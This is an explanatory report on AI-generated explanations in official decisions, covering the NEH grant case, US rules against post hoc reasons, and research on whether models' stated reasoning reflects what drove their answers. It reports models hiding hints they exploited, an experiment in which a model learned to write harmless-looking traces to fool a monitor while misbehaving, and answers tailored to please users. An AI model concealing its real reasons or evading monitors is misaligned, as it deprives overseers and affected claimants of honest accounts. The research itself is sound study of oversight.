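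McMahon was less suspicious of ChatGPT's rationales when she addressed the claim of racial and other discrimination. She wrote that in hundreds of cases the rationale "makes clear" that ChatGPT answered yes solely because a project involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier suggestion that ChatGPT was making up reasons to satisfy Fox, since made-up reasons are poor evidence of what drove its answers.

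McMahon had better evidence in a pair of grants for projects about veterans. One would have paid for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, and ChatGPT answered yes, citing the aim to "uplift and recognize" their contributions. The other would have brought veterans and people in West Texas together to read war literature, and ChatGPT answered no, because the project "focuses on veterans". She concluded that the difference was ethnicity.

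She may well be right, but the two descriptions also differed in other ways. One was about honouring people's service and the other about reading books. A proper counterfactual would change only the words "Chinese American" in the first description.

Fox had endorsed ChatGPT's sentences, so the finding of discrimination didn't depend on whether they showed what drove the model's output. Asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he said, "It's focused on a singular race." Before meeting NEH's leaders, he had searched grant descriptions for a list of words he called "Detection Codes", which included "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay". If Fox had been more guarded and had not used such a list, the grant holders would have had to rely much more on the generated sentences.

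### The rule against reasons made up afterwards

US courts judge a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. If those grounds were bad, the agency's lawyers can't save the decision by offering better ones in court. Judges disregard these post hoc rationalisations, however sensible they are.

The rule is part of the law on how agencies must explain their decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a dispute over an agency's withdrawal of a car-safety requirement, the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its action. An agency fails this test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem.

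In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a plausible reason because it didn't match the evidence of how the decision had really been reached. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to ask about citizenship in the census, and said that the answers would help to enforce voting-rights law. The Court said that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions", because reviewing contrived ones would be an "empty ritual".

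A court can apply this rule only if it knows how the agency decided. In the NEH case, the government first gave McMahon 27 documents as its record of the decision. None of them showed the keyword searches or the use of ChatGPT. In December 2025 she held that the record contained "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected for termination" and ordered the government to complete it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which included the first evidence of how Fox had used ChatGPT.

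That order has a practical consequence for any agency whose officials rely on a language model's answers. The record must include everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, so the answers belong in it. By the same logic, so do the prompts and the text the officials submitted. Nobody can rerun the model to test its explanation without the exact prompt and input. In this case the material survived because Fox had pasted it into spreadsheets. The officials also had self-deleting messages on Signal, a messaging app.

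The government's lawyers later argued that the cancellations had served legitimate aims, such as rewarding merit and cutting waste. McMahon found no evidence that anyone at DOGE had compared the merit of different projects. The government had given different reasons in its spreadsheet, in its letters and in court.

### Whose reasons count?

The American rule resembles a test of faithfulness, but the court examines why the officials cancelled a grant, whereas a test of faithfulness would examine what made ChatGPT answer yes.

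Suppose tests showed that ChatGPT said yes to the flap books only because their description mentioned a university. Its sentence about inclusivity would then be an unfaithful explanation of its answer. But if Fox read that sentence, believed it and cancelled the grant because of it, inclusivity would still be his real reason. A record that included the sentence would accurately explain his decision, even though the sentence misstated why ChatGPT said yes.

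An explanation could also be faithful to the model and still be a post hoc rationalisation of the official's decision. ChatGPT's sentence might describe exactly what drove its answer, while the official had already decided to cancel every grant from the Biden years and only wanted something to put in the column. The cancellation of nearly all the unmarked grants gives some reason to suspect this. McMahon nevertheless found that DOGE had cancelled the marked grants because of their DEI label alone. That finding is compatible with the other cancellations, because officials can act on a label even if they would have found another reason without it.

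She also held that it did not matter whether the label was correct. Once DOGE had marked a grant as DEI, it was set to be cancelled, whatever the project was about. This let the grant holders challenge all the cancellations together without arguing over the content of more than a thousand projects.

The government argued that if the classifications discriminated against particular viewpoints, ChatGPT was responsible. McMahon rejected this defence, holding that AI-generated classifications become the government's own when it adopts them in its official actions. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify one that he had reviewed and rejected.

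The people affected can therefore use the emails and testimony to hold an agency responsible for a model's output, without needing an expert on neural networks to find out how the model produced it. But this approach does not require the agency to check whether the model's explanation is faithful. An official could sincerely adopt a false account of why the model recommended something, and the record would still show that the official's reason was genuine.

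*State Farm* might close part of that gap, because it requires agencies to examine the relevant data. An official who can say only that the model answered yes has hardly done so. Repeating the model's explanation without looking at the file is not much better, since the explanation may describe neither the file nor how the model used it.

### What the court decided

McMahon did not rule on this point because she left the Administrative Procedure Act claims undecided. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had raised doubts about whether her court could hear such claims over cancelled grants. The rule about genuine reasons helped bring out the evidence, but she based her judgment on other grounds.

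She found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because DOGE had penalised projects for a viewpoint it associated with them and for their connection with the Biden administration. The cancellations also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose which grants to cancel. DOGE also had no legal authority over NEH's grants, which Congress had entrusted to the agency's chair.

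None of this prohibits an agency from using a language model to sort its grants or write its reasons. If a chair with full authority had used the same method to find recipients who were late with their reports, the prompt would be just as short and the answers just as unreliable, but it would be hard to call the decisions viewpoint discrimination. The recipients would probably have to argue that the decisions were poorly reasoned, which is the kind of claim McMahon left open.

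She ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and banned it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay the money immediately, because claims for payment may belong in a different court.

In August 2025, the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, separately appealed an earlier decision that had dismissed some of its claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. This appeal concerns the closing of NEH offices and programmes, and the appeal court had scheduled arguments for 29 May 2026, according to the council's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026). It does not challenge the ruling on the cancelled grants.

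### A tax order in Gujarat

In August 2026, the High Court of Gujarat in India ruled on generated reasons that were much easier to check. A state tax officer in Surat had relied on AI-generated case law in a goods and services tax cancellation order against a business called Faiz Enterprise. LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reported that the court quashed both the order and the appeal proceedings that followed it. The court also ordered strict verification and human oversight, and warned of contempt of court.

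A "DEI Rationale" can't be looked up in a database, as a legal judgment can, to see whether it exists. The sentence about the Colfax documentary described the film fairly, and the dispute was about whether that made the film DEI. To settle this, someone would have had to define the term and read the application, and Fox's prompt involved neither step.

The tax order failed because its grounds were false, but it may still have given the officer's actual reasons. If the officer believed the cases were real, the decision did rest on them, and a rule against post hoc rationalisation would not have caught the problem.

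Checking citations would not have exposed an unfaithful explanation either. Suppose a tax office's model recommends cancelling a registration because of the business's postcode, then writes a justification that cites three real and relevant judgments. An officer who looks up all three can confirm that they exist and are relevant, but won't learn that the recommendation was based on the postcode.

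## Do language models leave out the factors that changed their answers?

The tax officer could test whether the postcode affected the model's output by changing it and running the case again, then check whether the model's justification mentioned it. Researchers have run many versions of this experiment since 2023. They usually add a hint to an exam question, so that they know exactly what they changed and which answer the hint favours.

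### How the experiment works

Suppose a benefit is open to every legal resident, whatever their nationality. Testers take 1,000 old applications from citizens, and the benefit office's model recommends approving 600 of them. The testers replace the nationality in every file with a foreign one, leave everything else alone and run the model again. It now recommends refusing 60 of the 600. (All these numbers are invented.)

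Only those 60 files are relevant, since nothing suggests that nationality changed the result in the other 540. Six of the 60 explanations (10%) mention nationality. The other 54 give reasons such as a gap in the applicant's work history, although the gap was already there when the model recommended approval.

Some of the 60 recommendations may have changed by chance. When the testers rerun the 600 files unchanged, they get 20 refusals, so nationality probably accounts for about 40 of the 60. Even if all six mentions are among those 40, the mention rate is only 15%.

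The office also needs to know how often nationality changes the recommendation, which here is about one approval in fifteen. If nationality affected a model's recommendation in only one file and its explanation left that out, the model would have a mention rate of zero but would do much less harm.

### The first results

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential version of the experiment, which Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. Turpin's team arranged the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' step-by-step explanations supported the chosen answer and never mentioned the pattern.

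Reasoning models write a long trace before answering, so they have more room to mention a hint. Anthropic tested two of them, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the study added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

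The study also looked at models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward. They used the hints more and more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Still, training a model to reason seems to make it mention hints more often. Barez and colleagues cite a test by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training.

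### Have newer models improved?

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. The five hints that consisted of added text produced 10,276 switches to the hinted answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the traces acknowledged relying on the hint. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size had little to do with its rate.

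Much of the increase from 25% and 39% probably comes from differences between the tests. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young's explanations for the rise are that the new hints were more explicit, the judge counted more as an acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since the first study.

The pass rate depends heavily on the method of judging. When Young searched the traces for keywords and sent only the unclear ones to a panel of models, 82.6% of the same cases passed. For a hint attributed to a professor, this method passed 97.3% of traces, while Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge passed 53.9%. A keyword search would count a trace as disclosing the hint if it mentioned the professor's opinion, even if it then presented the answer as the product of independent working.

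The rates also varied with the kind of hint:

| What the added text told the model | Traces that acknowledged relying on it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key had revealed this answer | 79.4% |

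The first row is a concern for any agency that uses one model for both first decisions and appeals. If the case file includes the model's earlier refusal, the model gets much the same hint.

These figures describe the traces, which a claimant would rarely see. Young also searched the traces and final answers separately for keywords, and found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but it may be missing because final answers are short and leave out most of the working. A refusal letter based on the final answer would usually omit the hint, even when the trace contained it.

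An agency could keep and check a model's reasoning traces, but it may not be able to get them. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, left closed commercial models out of their experiments because the public can't see those models' traces. Traces from newer models may also reveal less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its trace.

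### Comparing the reasons with the facts that matter

A hint experiment tests one fact that the testers chose in advance. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to test many of the facts in a question and compare their influence on the answer with the reasons the model gives.

One of their examples has two candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A is a 54-year-old man who is intelligent and compassionate, and Candidate B is a 26-year-old woman who likes helping people and solves problems well. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred Candidate A, now a woman, in 70%. None of the explanations mentioned gender. One explanation from the first version praised Candidate B's problem-solving skills, and one from the second praised Candidate A's age and experience.

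To do this for a whole set of questions, the researchers have a second language model list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages or genders. The second model then rewrites the question, replacing one concept with a plausible alternative or removing it, while trying to keep the rest the same. The model under test answers every version 50 times.

The researchers measure a concept's influence by how far the distribution of answers moves. For a concept C with alternative values c′, the causal effect is

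CE(C) = average over c′ of D_KL( P(answer | question with c′) ‖ P(answer | original question) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, the raw nursing percentages give 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.

Fifty answers give a noisy estimate, so the researchers fit one statistical model to all the questions. They assume that concepts of the same kind, such as facts about people's identity, have effects of similar size. This makes the estimates steadier but could understate the effect of an unusually influential fact.

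They then calculate how often the explanations imply that each concept affected the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the causal effects. A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their influence, and a score near 0 means how often a concept is cited has almost no relation to its influence.

The social-bias test used 30 deliberately ambiguous questions about pairs of people, adapted from Turpin and colleagues. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges are too wide for the ranking to mean much. Explanations from the two GPT models consistently cited people's behavior, whether or not it affected the answer, and omitted their identities.

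In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. One asks for help with the measurements, the other checks the oven, and the model has to choose who is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and the GPT models' explanations cited the ambiguity of the actions. But when Matton and colleagues removed the mentions of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, even though the actions were just as ambiguous. The researchers attribute the change to safety training, which steers models away from judging people in sensitive groups.

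That caution is welcome here, but the explanation for it is still wrong. If a benefit model gave no recommendation whenever a file mentioned a disability, and its explanation cited unclear evidence, the office might keep asking disabled claimants for more documents.

The medical test used 30 exam questions about imaginary patients. The researchers removed facts rather than changing them, because a slight change to a clinical value might mean nothing or a great deal. The scores were lower: 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One patient was a 19-year-old cheerleader who had collapsed and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, so a doctor checking the explanations would have concentrated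 on the wrong evidence.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method also depends on the second language model, which sometimes made mistakes when it edited questions or read explanations. The method can also fail when facts are closely connected, as they often are in a real file. For example, changing a claimant's nationality may make no sense unless her immigration status changes too.

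### What happens without planted hints?

Planted hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours refusal, don't appear in real benefit files, so they could make models look either better or worse than they are in ordinary use. A conspicuous hint is easy to mention. Models may also be less likely to mention helpful hints. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. All of Young's own hints pointed to wrong answers, so influences that lead to a reasonable answer may go unmentioned more often than the 2026 results suggest.

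Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without using hints. They put pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" to 15 leading models and one model without chat training, asking each question in a separate conversation. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, must be wrong once. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually said no when asked whether an Indian river was south of an Argentine salt flat, and reasoned from the hemispheres. It also usually said no when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, arguing that the comparison made no sense for places on different continents. Other models gave the same film different release dates in the two conversations, and each date supported the answer given in that conversation.

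The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one of the two questions and also leaned towards yes or no across similar questions. By this standard, 13.49% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs were unfaithful, against 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning trace. The last figure is not directly comparable with the 25% mention rate for the same model in Anthropic's study, because the 0.04% is a share of all pairs, most of which the model had no trouble with, while the 25% is a share of the answers that a hint had changed.

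The wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls, so that its stated reasoning, though based on the wrong facts, is really how it reached the wrong answer. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because they could detect some of the lean towards yes or no inside the model before it began its reasoning.

The most relevant evidence comes from decisions about people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on job, loan and university applications. A language model suggested factors that might affect a decision and, for each factor, wrote two versions of each application that differed only in that factor. The researchers counted the decisions that changed in each direction. If changing nationality in the invented benefit office had also turned 20 of the 400 refusals into approvals, the net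 effect would be 40 out of 1,000 (60 minus 20), or 4 percentage points.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its explanation for the rejection treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, while its explanation for the approval said that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

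The unmentioned effects the researchers found ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The gender effects all favoured women, and the race and ethnicity effects all favoured minorities, although the researchers warn that other features of the test applications may have influenced the direction of these effects. Two of the models also approved more loans when the application had a formal tone. This would matter in a benefit office, where claimants with professional help probably write more formally.

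These results may understate the problem. The researchers set aside any factor that a model cited in more than 30% of the changed decisions, and they counted a sentence dismissing the factor as a citation. Religion could therefore change a model's decisions and not count as unmentioned, because the model had called it irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast, which had the fewest unmentioned effects, often commented on applicants' demographics and, in loan cases, called them irrelevant.

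Rewriting an application to change one factor may also change others. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason, and some flawed ones probably got through. The loan and university applications were also synthetic. But the basic finding doesn't depend on planted hints, because real applications also reveal religion, gender and writing style.

### Why do models leave drivers out?

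Language models may leave out factors that changed their answers partly because training rewards convincing text, whether or not it is true. Directly rewarding reasoning traces that look good can make the problem worse. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model's reward depended partly on a monitor's assessment of its trace. The model learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave.

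However, this can't be the only cause. In the test with reversed questions, Arcuschin and colleagues included a version of Llama 3.1 that had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. It was unfaithful on 3.25% of pairs, compared with 2.09% for a similar model that had also been trained as an assistant.

Another possible cause is that a model has no reliable way to put its computation into words. A transformer does many things at once, but an explanation describes one step after another. To find the square root of 144, a model might recall the answer, calculate it and recognise a similar problem in parallel, but its explanation will probably describe only the calculation. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the explanation, and the model still answered 12.

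Much of this evidence comes from small models, and it explains some omissions better than others. A hint in the prompt is already in words, so a model can repeat it, and most traces in Young's experiment did. An applicant's writing style may affect the computation in many small ways that no phrase in the file describes. If so, training a model to mention hints more often would not necessarily make it mention style more often. In the loan study, a reasoning model and a related model without reasoning training had the same number of unmentioned biases, which fits this idea, although one pair of models doesn't prove much.

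Models also tend to fit their answers to the user, as the judge suspected in the NEH case. Young's results are consistent with this, because the two hints that relied on social pressure, the professor's opinion and the model's own earlier answer, had the lowest acknowledgement rates. But a tendency to agree would explain why the answer changed better than why the explanation omitted the hint. The ranking of hints by acknowledgement rate isn't stable either. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that smaller models' traces mentioned a professor's opinion more readily than a data tag.

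### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object to how researchers interpret hint experiments. They argue that every explanation leaves something out, so a trace that fails to mention a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful by the usual standard. When they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their tests, and in 60% of cases in one test. In those cases, the trace had contributed to the original answer even though it did not mention the hint.

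This is good evidence that a trace can affect the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the trace gives the real reasons for that answer. A model might use the professor's hint to choose which arguments to write down, and those arguments might then lead it to the professor's answer. Removing the arguments would change the answer, but someone reading the trace still wouldn't know that the professor had influenced it.

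The same paper tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. With the professor's hint, the probability that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B but below 0.5 for the other two models. More attempts made little difference for hints in data tags or visual patterns.

The 0.9 could reflect a much lower chance that any single explanation mentions the hint. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. The result shows that the model can mention the hint but not how often it does, which matters because a claimant gets only one letter.

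How much an omission matters depends on what the explanation is meant to do. In the loan example, the debt ratio may have affected the decision. If the case was borderline, a lower ratio might have led to approval whatever the applicant's religion. A trace that mentioned only the ratio would then be accurate but incomplete. However, a letter meant to give the principal reasons for a refusal, as American credit law requires, is wrong if it leaves out one of them. Barez and colleagues similarly require a faithful explanation to identify every causally important factor, though it need not describe every internal computation.

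Language models can also give unrelated reasons in place of the factor that changed their answer. Hao and colleagues inserted a sentence into models' reasoning traces telling them to leave an obvious name off a list, such as Einstein from the greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The models usually complied, but when asked why the name was missing, they mostly gave unrelated reasons, such as the need to include a range of scientific fields. Their answers mentioned the inserted reason more often when it was respectable than when it was offensive. The set-up is artificial because the models had not produced the inserted sentence themselves. But it suggests that if an official asks a model whether an applicant's nationality affected its recommendation, a denial is weak evidence.

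## Do generated explanations help predict what a model will do?

An incomplete explanation can still help people predict what a model will do. Suppose a benefit office's model refuses a claim and explains that the claimant worked too few weeks last year. A reader would guess that the model would approve the same claim if the claimant had worked more weeks. The office can test this guess by adding weeks to the claim and rerunning the model. Simulatability is how well someone who has read an explanation can make such predictions about related cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases a test of faithfulness on simulatability.

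Mayne and colleagues wanted a replacement for hint experiments, which are informative only when a hint changes the answer. According to them, the usual hints now rarely change the most advanced models' answers, and Anthropic stopped using its hint test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The open-weight models Young tested still switched answers thousands of times, so the older method works on some models. A prediction test doesn't depend on misleading the model, because even a very good model should change its answer when the relevant facts change.

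### How the test works

Mayne's team used seven public datasets. Six cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income and bank marketing, and the seventh consists of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. A model reads a short description, answers a yes-or-no question about it and explains its answer. For example, it might read about a man in his forties with chest pain and normal cholesterol, and answer whether he has heart disease.

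The researchers then look in the same dataset for a second record that differs from the first in at most two features. They use existing records because invented ones can describe impossible cases. When they applied Matton and colleagues' rewriting method to the breast cancer data, it produced medically inconsistent patient records. They paired the moral dilemmas by a separate procedure.

Five other language models act as readers. Each is given the first case, the original model's answer and the second case, and predicts how the original model will answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers also give the second case to the original model to check the predictions.

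If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is

Normalized Simulatability Gain = (A with explanation − A without explanation) / (1 − A without explanation)

The readers predicted GPT-5.2's behavior correctly 72.50% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% of the time with them. That is a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, or a score of 0.347, which means the explanations removed about a third of the readers' errors. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction with the explanations, 0 would mean they made no difference, and a negative score would mean readers did better without them.

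### Explanations helped, but so did other models' explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%.

| Model explaining itself | Correct predictions without explanation | Correct predictions with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
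| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Without an explanation, readers expected the answer to change too often, and part of the gain came from correcting this. The weakest reader wrongly predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 20%. For the strongest reader, the rate fell from 17% to 12%. The two strongest readers gained only about 5 points in overall accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, so a more expert reader might gain even less.

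Almost any sensible explanation might help readers predict what a model will do, even one with no connection to how the model reached its answer. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Readers did slightly better with the model's own explanation, even when the outside model was stronger. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with outside ones. The advantage in the other families was 1.7 to 3.0 points.

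In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's cited her low pay, junior position, age and education. Five readers then predicted GPT-5.2's answer for a second employee, who had more education and had stayed longer. All five were right when they used GPT-5.2's explanation and wrong when they used Claude's.

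The explanations therefore contain some information specific to the model, but most of their predictive benefit comes from content an outsider could also have written. The small advantage doesn't prove that models observe their own reasoning because, as Mayne and colleagues note, a model may instead have learned facts about its own habits during training.

The short explanations meant for users were also more useful than reasoning traces for predicting what a model would do. In the Qwen 3 family, they averaged 135 words, compared with 722 for the traces, and led to higher scores at every model size. The traces in Young's study disclosed hints far more often than the final answers did, but a reader has to find the relevant sentence among several hundred words.

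A reader can learn to predict a model's answers even if those answers are often wrong. On the questions with a known outcome, the models were right only about 57% of the time when they expressed high confidence.

### What would the errors mean for 100,000 decisions?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predict the second answer wrongly after reading it. Its conference page uses the stronger phrase "egregiously misleading". The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B.

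In one of the car dilemmas, the car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

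If an agency issued 100,000 decisions a year, at GPT-5.2's rate of 7.7%, about 7,700 explanations would mislead all five readers about a similar case. The full range of rates gives 5,800 to 15,100. If 30,000 of the decisions were refusals, then at 7.7% about 2,300 people would have a letter that could lead them to gather the wrong evidence for an appeal.

These numbers are only a rough guide. They may understate the problem because each claimant is a single reader rather than a group of five. The average reader of GPT-5.2's explanations was wrong about 18% of the time, which would mean 18,000 wrong predictions per 100,000 decisions if each decision raised one question about a similar case. The numbers may also overstate the harm done by the explanations, because readers would have got many of those cases wrong without any explanation, and the definition of "highly misleading" doesn't require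 them to have been right beforehand. Some errors also occur because models answer the same question differently on different runs. Even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have scored only 77.8%.

The type of decision matters even more. Averaged across models, the score was 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so its explanations made predictions worse. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%. Deciding whether a claimant had good cause to leave her job is partly a moral judgement, so the low scores may be a better guide to benefit decisions than the diabetes result.

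A benefit file is also much longer than a list of a dozen facts, and people read it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to guess a "robot's" yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question, first from its previous answer alone and then from that answer and its explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe that study's findings as positive too, but a language model generated the follow-up questions, which covered a single domain.

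An agency could replace these guesses with a measurement. It could draw pairs of similar claims from its own files, have caseworkers predict the model's output with and without the letter, and calculate the same score. It should also examine the worst cases, since a good average can hide a group of claimants whose letters are usually wrong. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

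### Is the explanation enough on its own?

*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) uses a harder test, which is whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to account for the model's output. Other inputs that fit a sufficient explanation should produce the same output, or the same mixture of outputs if the model's answers vary. Language models' explanations generally failed this test.

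The difficulty is deciding which other inputs to try. With feature attribution, a tester can keep the selected features and vary the rest. A paragraph of prose has no such list, so Nguyen and colleagues have the model produce the test cases itself:

1. The model answers the original question and explains its answer.
2. It receives the explanation and writes new inputs that would fit it.
3. It answers each new input.
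4. The researchers compare the new outputs with the original ones.

This favours the model, because it can fill gaps in the explanation with its own assumptions about what a typical case looks like. Even so, the explanations were generally insufficient. Larger and more accurate models did little better, so the next model probably won't solve the problem. The results also agreed with those of tests that plant a particular bias, where both kinds of test were possible.

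Nguyen and colleagues also prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one set of inputs and insufficient for another, unless the model gives the same output for every input that fits the explanation. Suppose a benefit model refuses a claim only if the claimant worked too few weeks and the hearing transcript is long, but its explanation mentions only the weeks. If every transcript in an office is long, the model refuses everyone with too few weeks, so the explanation is sufficient there. It is insufficient in an office with some short transcripts, because the model approves some people who worked too few weeks. A supplier's test results from one office may therefore be of little use to another office.

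Suppliers may also use "sufficient" to mean something else. In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) call an explanation sufficient if it supports the correct answer to an exam question, and they found that short explanations often do. An explanation could pass that test without revealing anything about how the model chose its answer.

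### Do models cite the factors that matter most?

Refusal letters usually list a few factors, so a regulator may want to test each factor separately. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, did this at the American bank BNY with eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. For each factor, they calculated two scores from three runs of the model:

- Necessity: the share of runs in which the output changes when only this factor changes.
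- Sufficiency: the share of runs in which the output stays the same when this factor stays and the tester hides or removes the others.

A factor can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary. If a loan applicant has no income and five missed payments, a lender's model might refuse her on either ground alone. Neither ground is then necessary, because the other would still be enough. If the refusal letter mentions only the missed payments, she could pay on time for a year and still be refused for having no income.

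The bank's researchers used two tasks with synthetic data. In one, a model matched a client, described by 18 facts, with one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt containing three or four suspicious passages, such as a request for illegal advice. In both tasks, the model also ranked the three factors that had most influenced its answer.

| | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt |
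|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's ranking with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of the model's ranking with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Responses where an uncited factor was more necessary than the weakest cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses where an uncited factor was more sufficient than the weakest cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked its cited factors perfectly by influence, and zero would mean that its ranking was unrelated to their influence. The models' explanations were partly informative. When the models were choosing an adviser, changing the factor they cited first altered the choice in 73% of runs on average, compared with 48% for the one they cited third. But changing the strongest factor they left out altered it in 70%. A lender that has to give the principal reasons for a refusal could easily omit one if it relied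 on a list like this.

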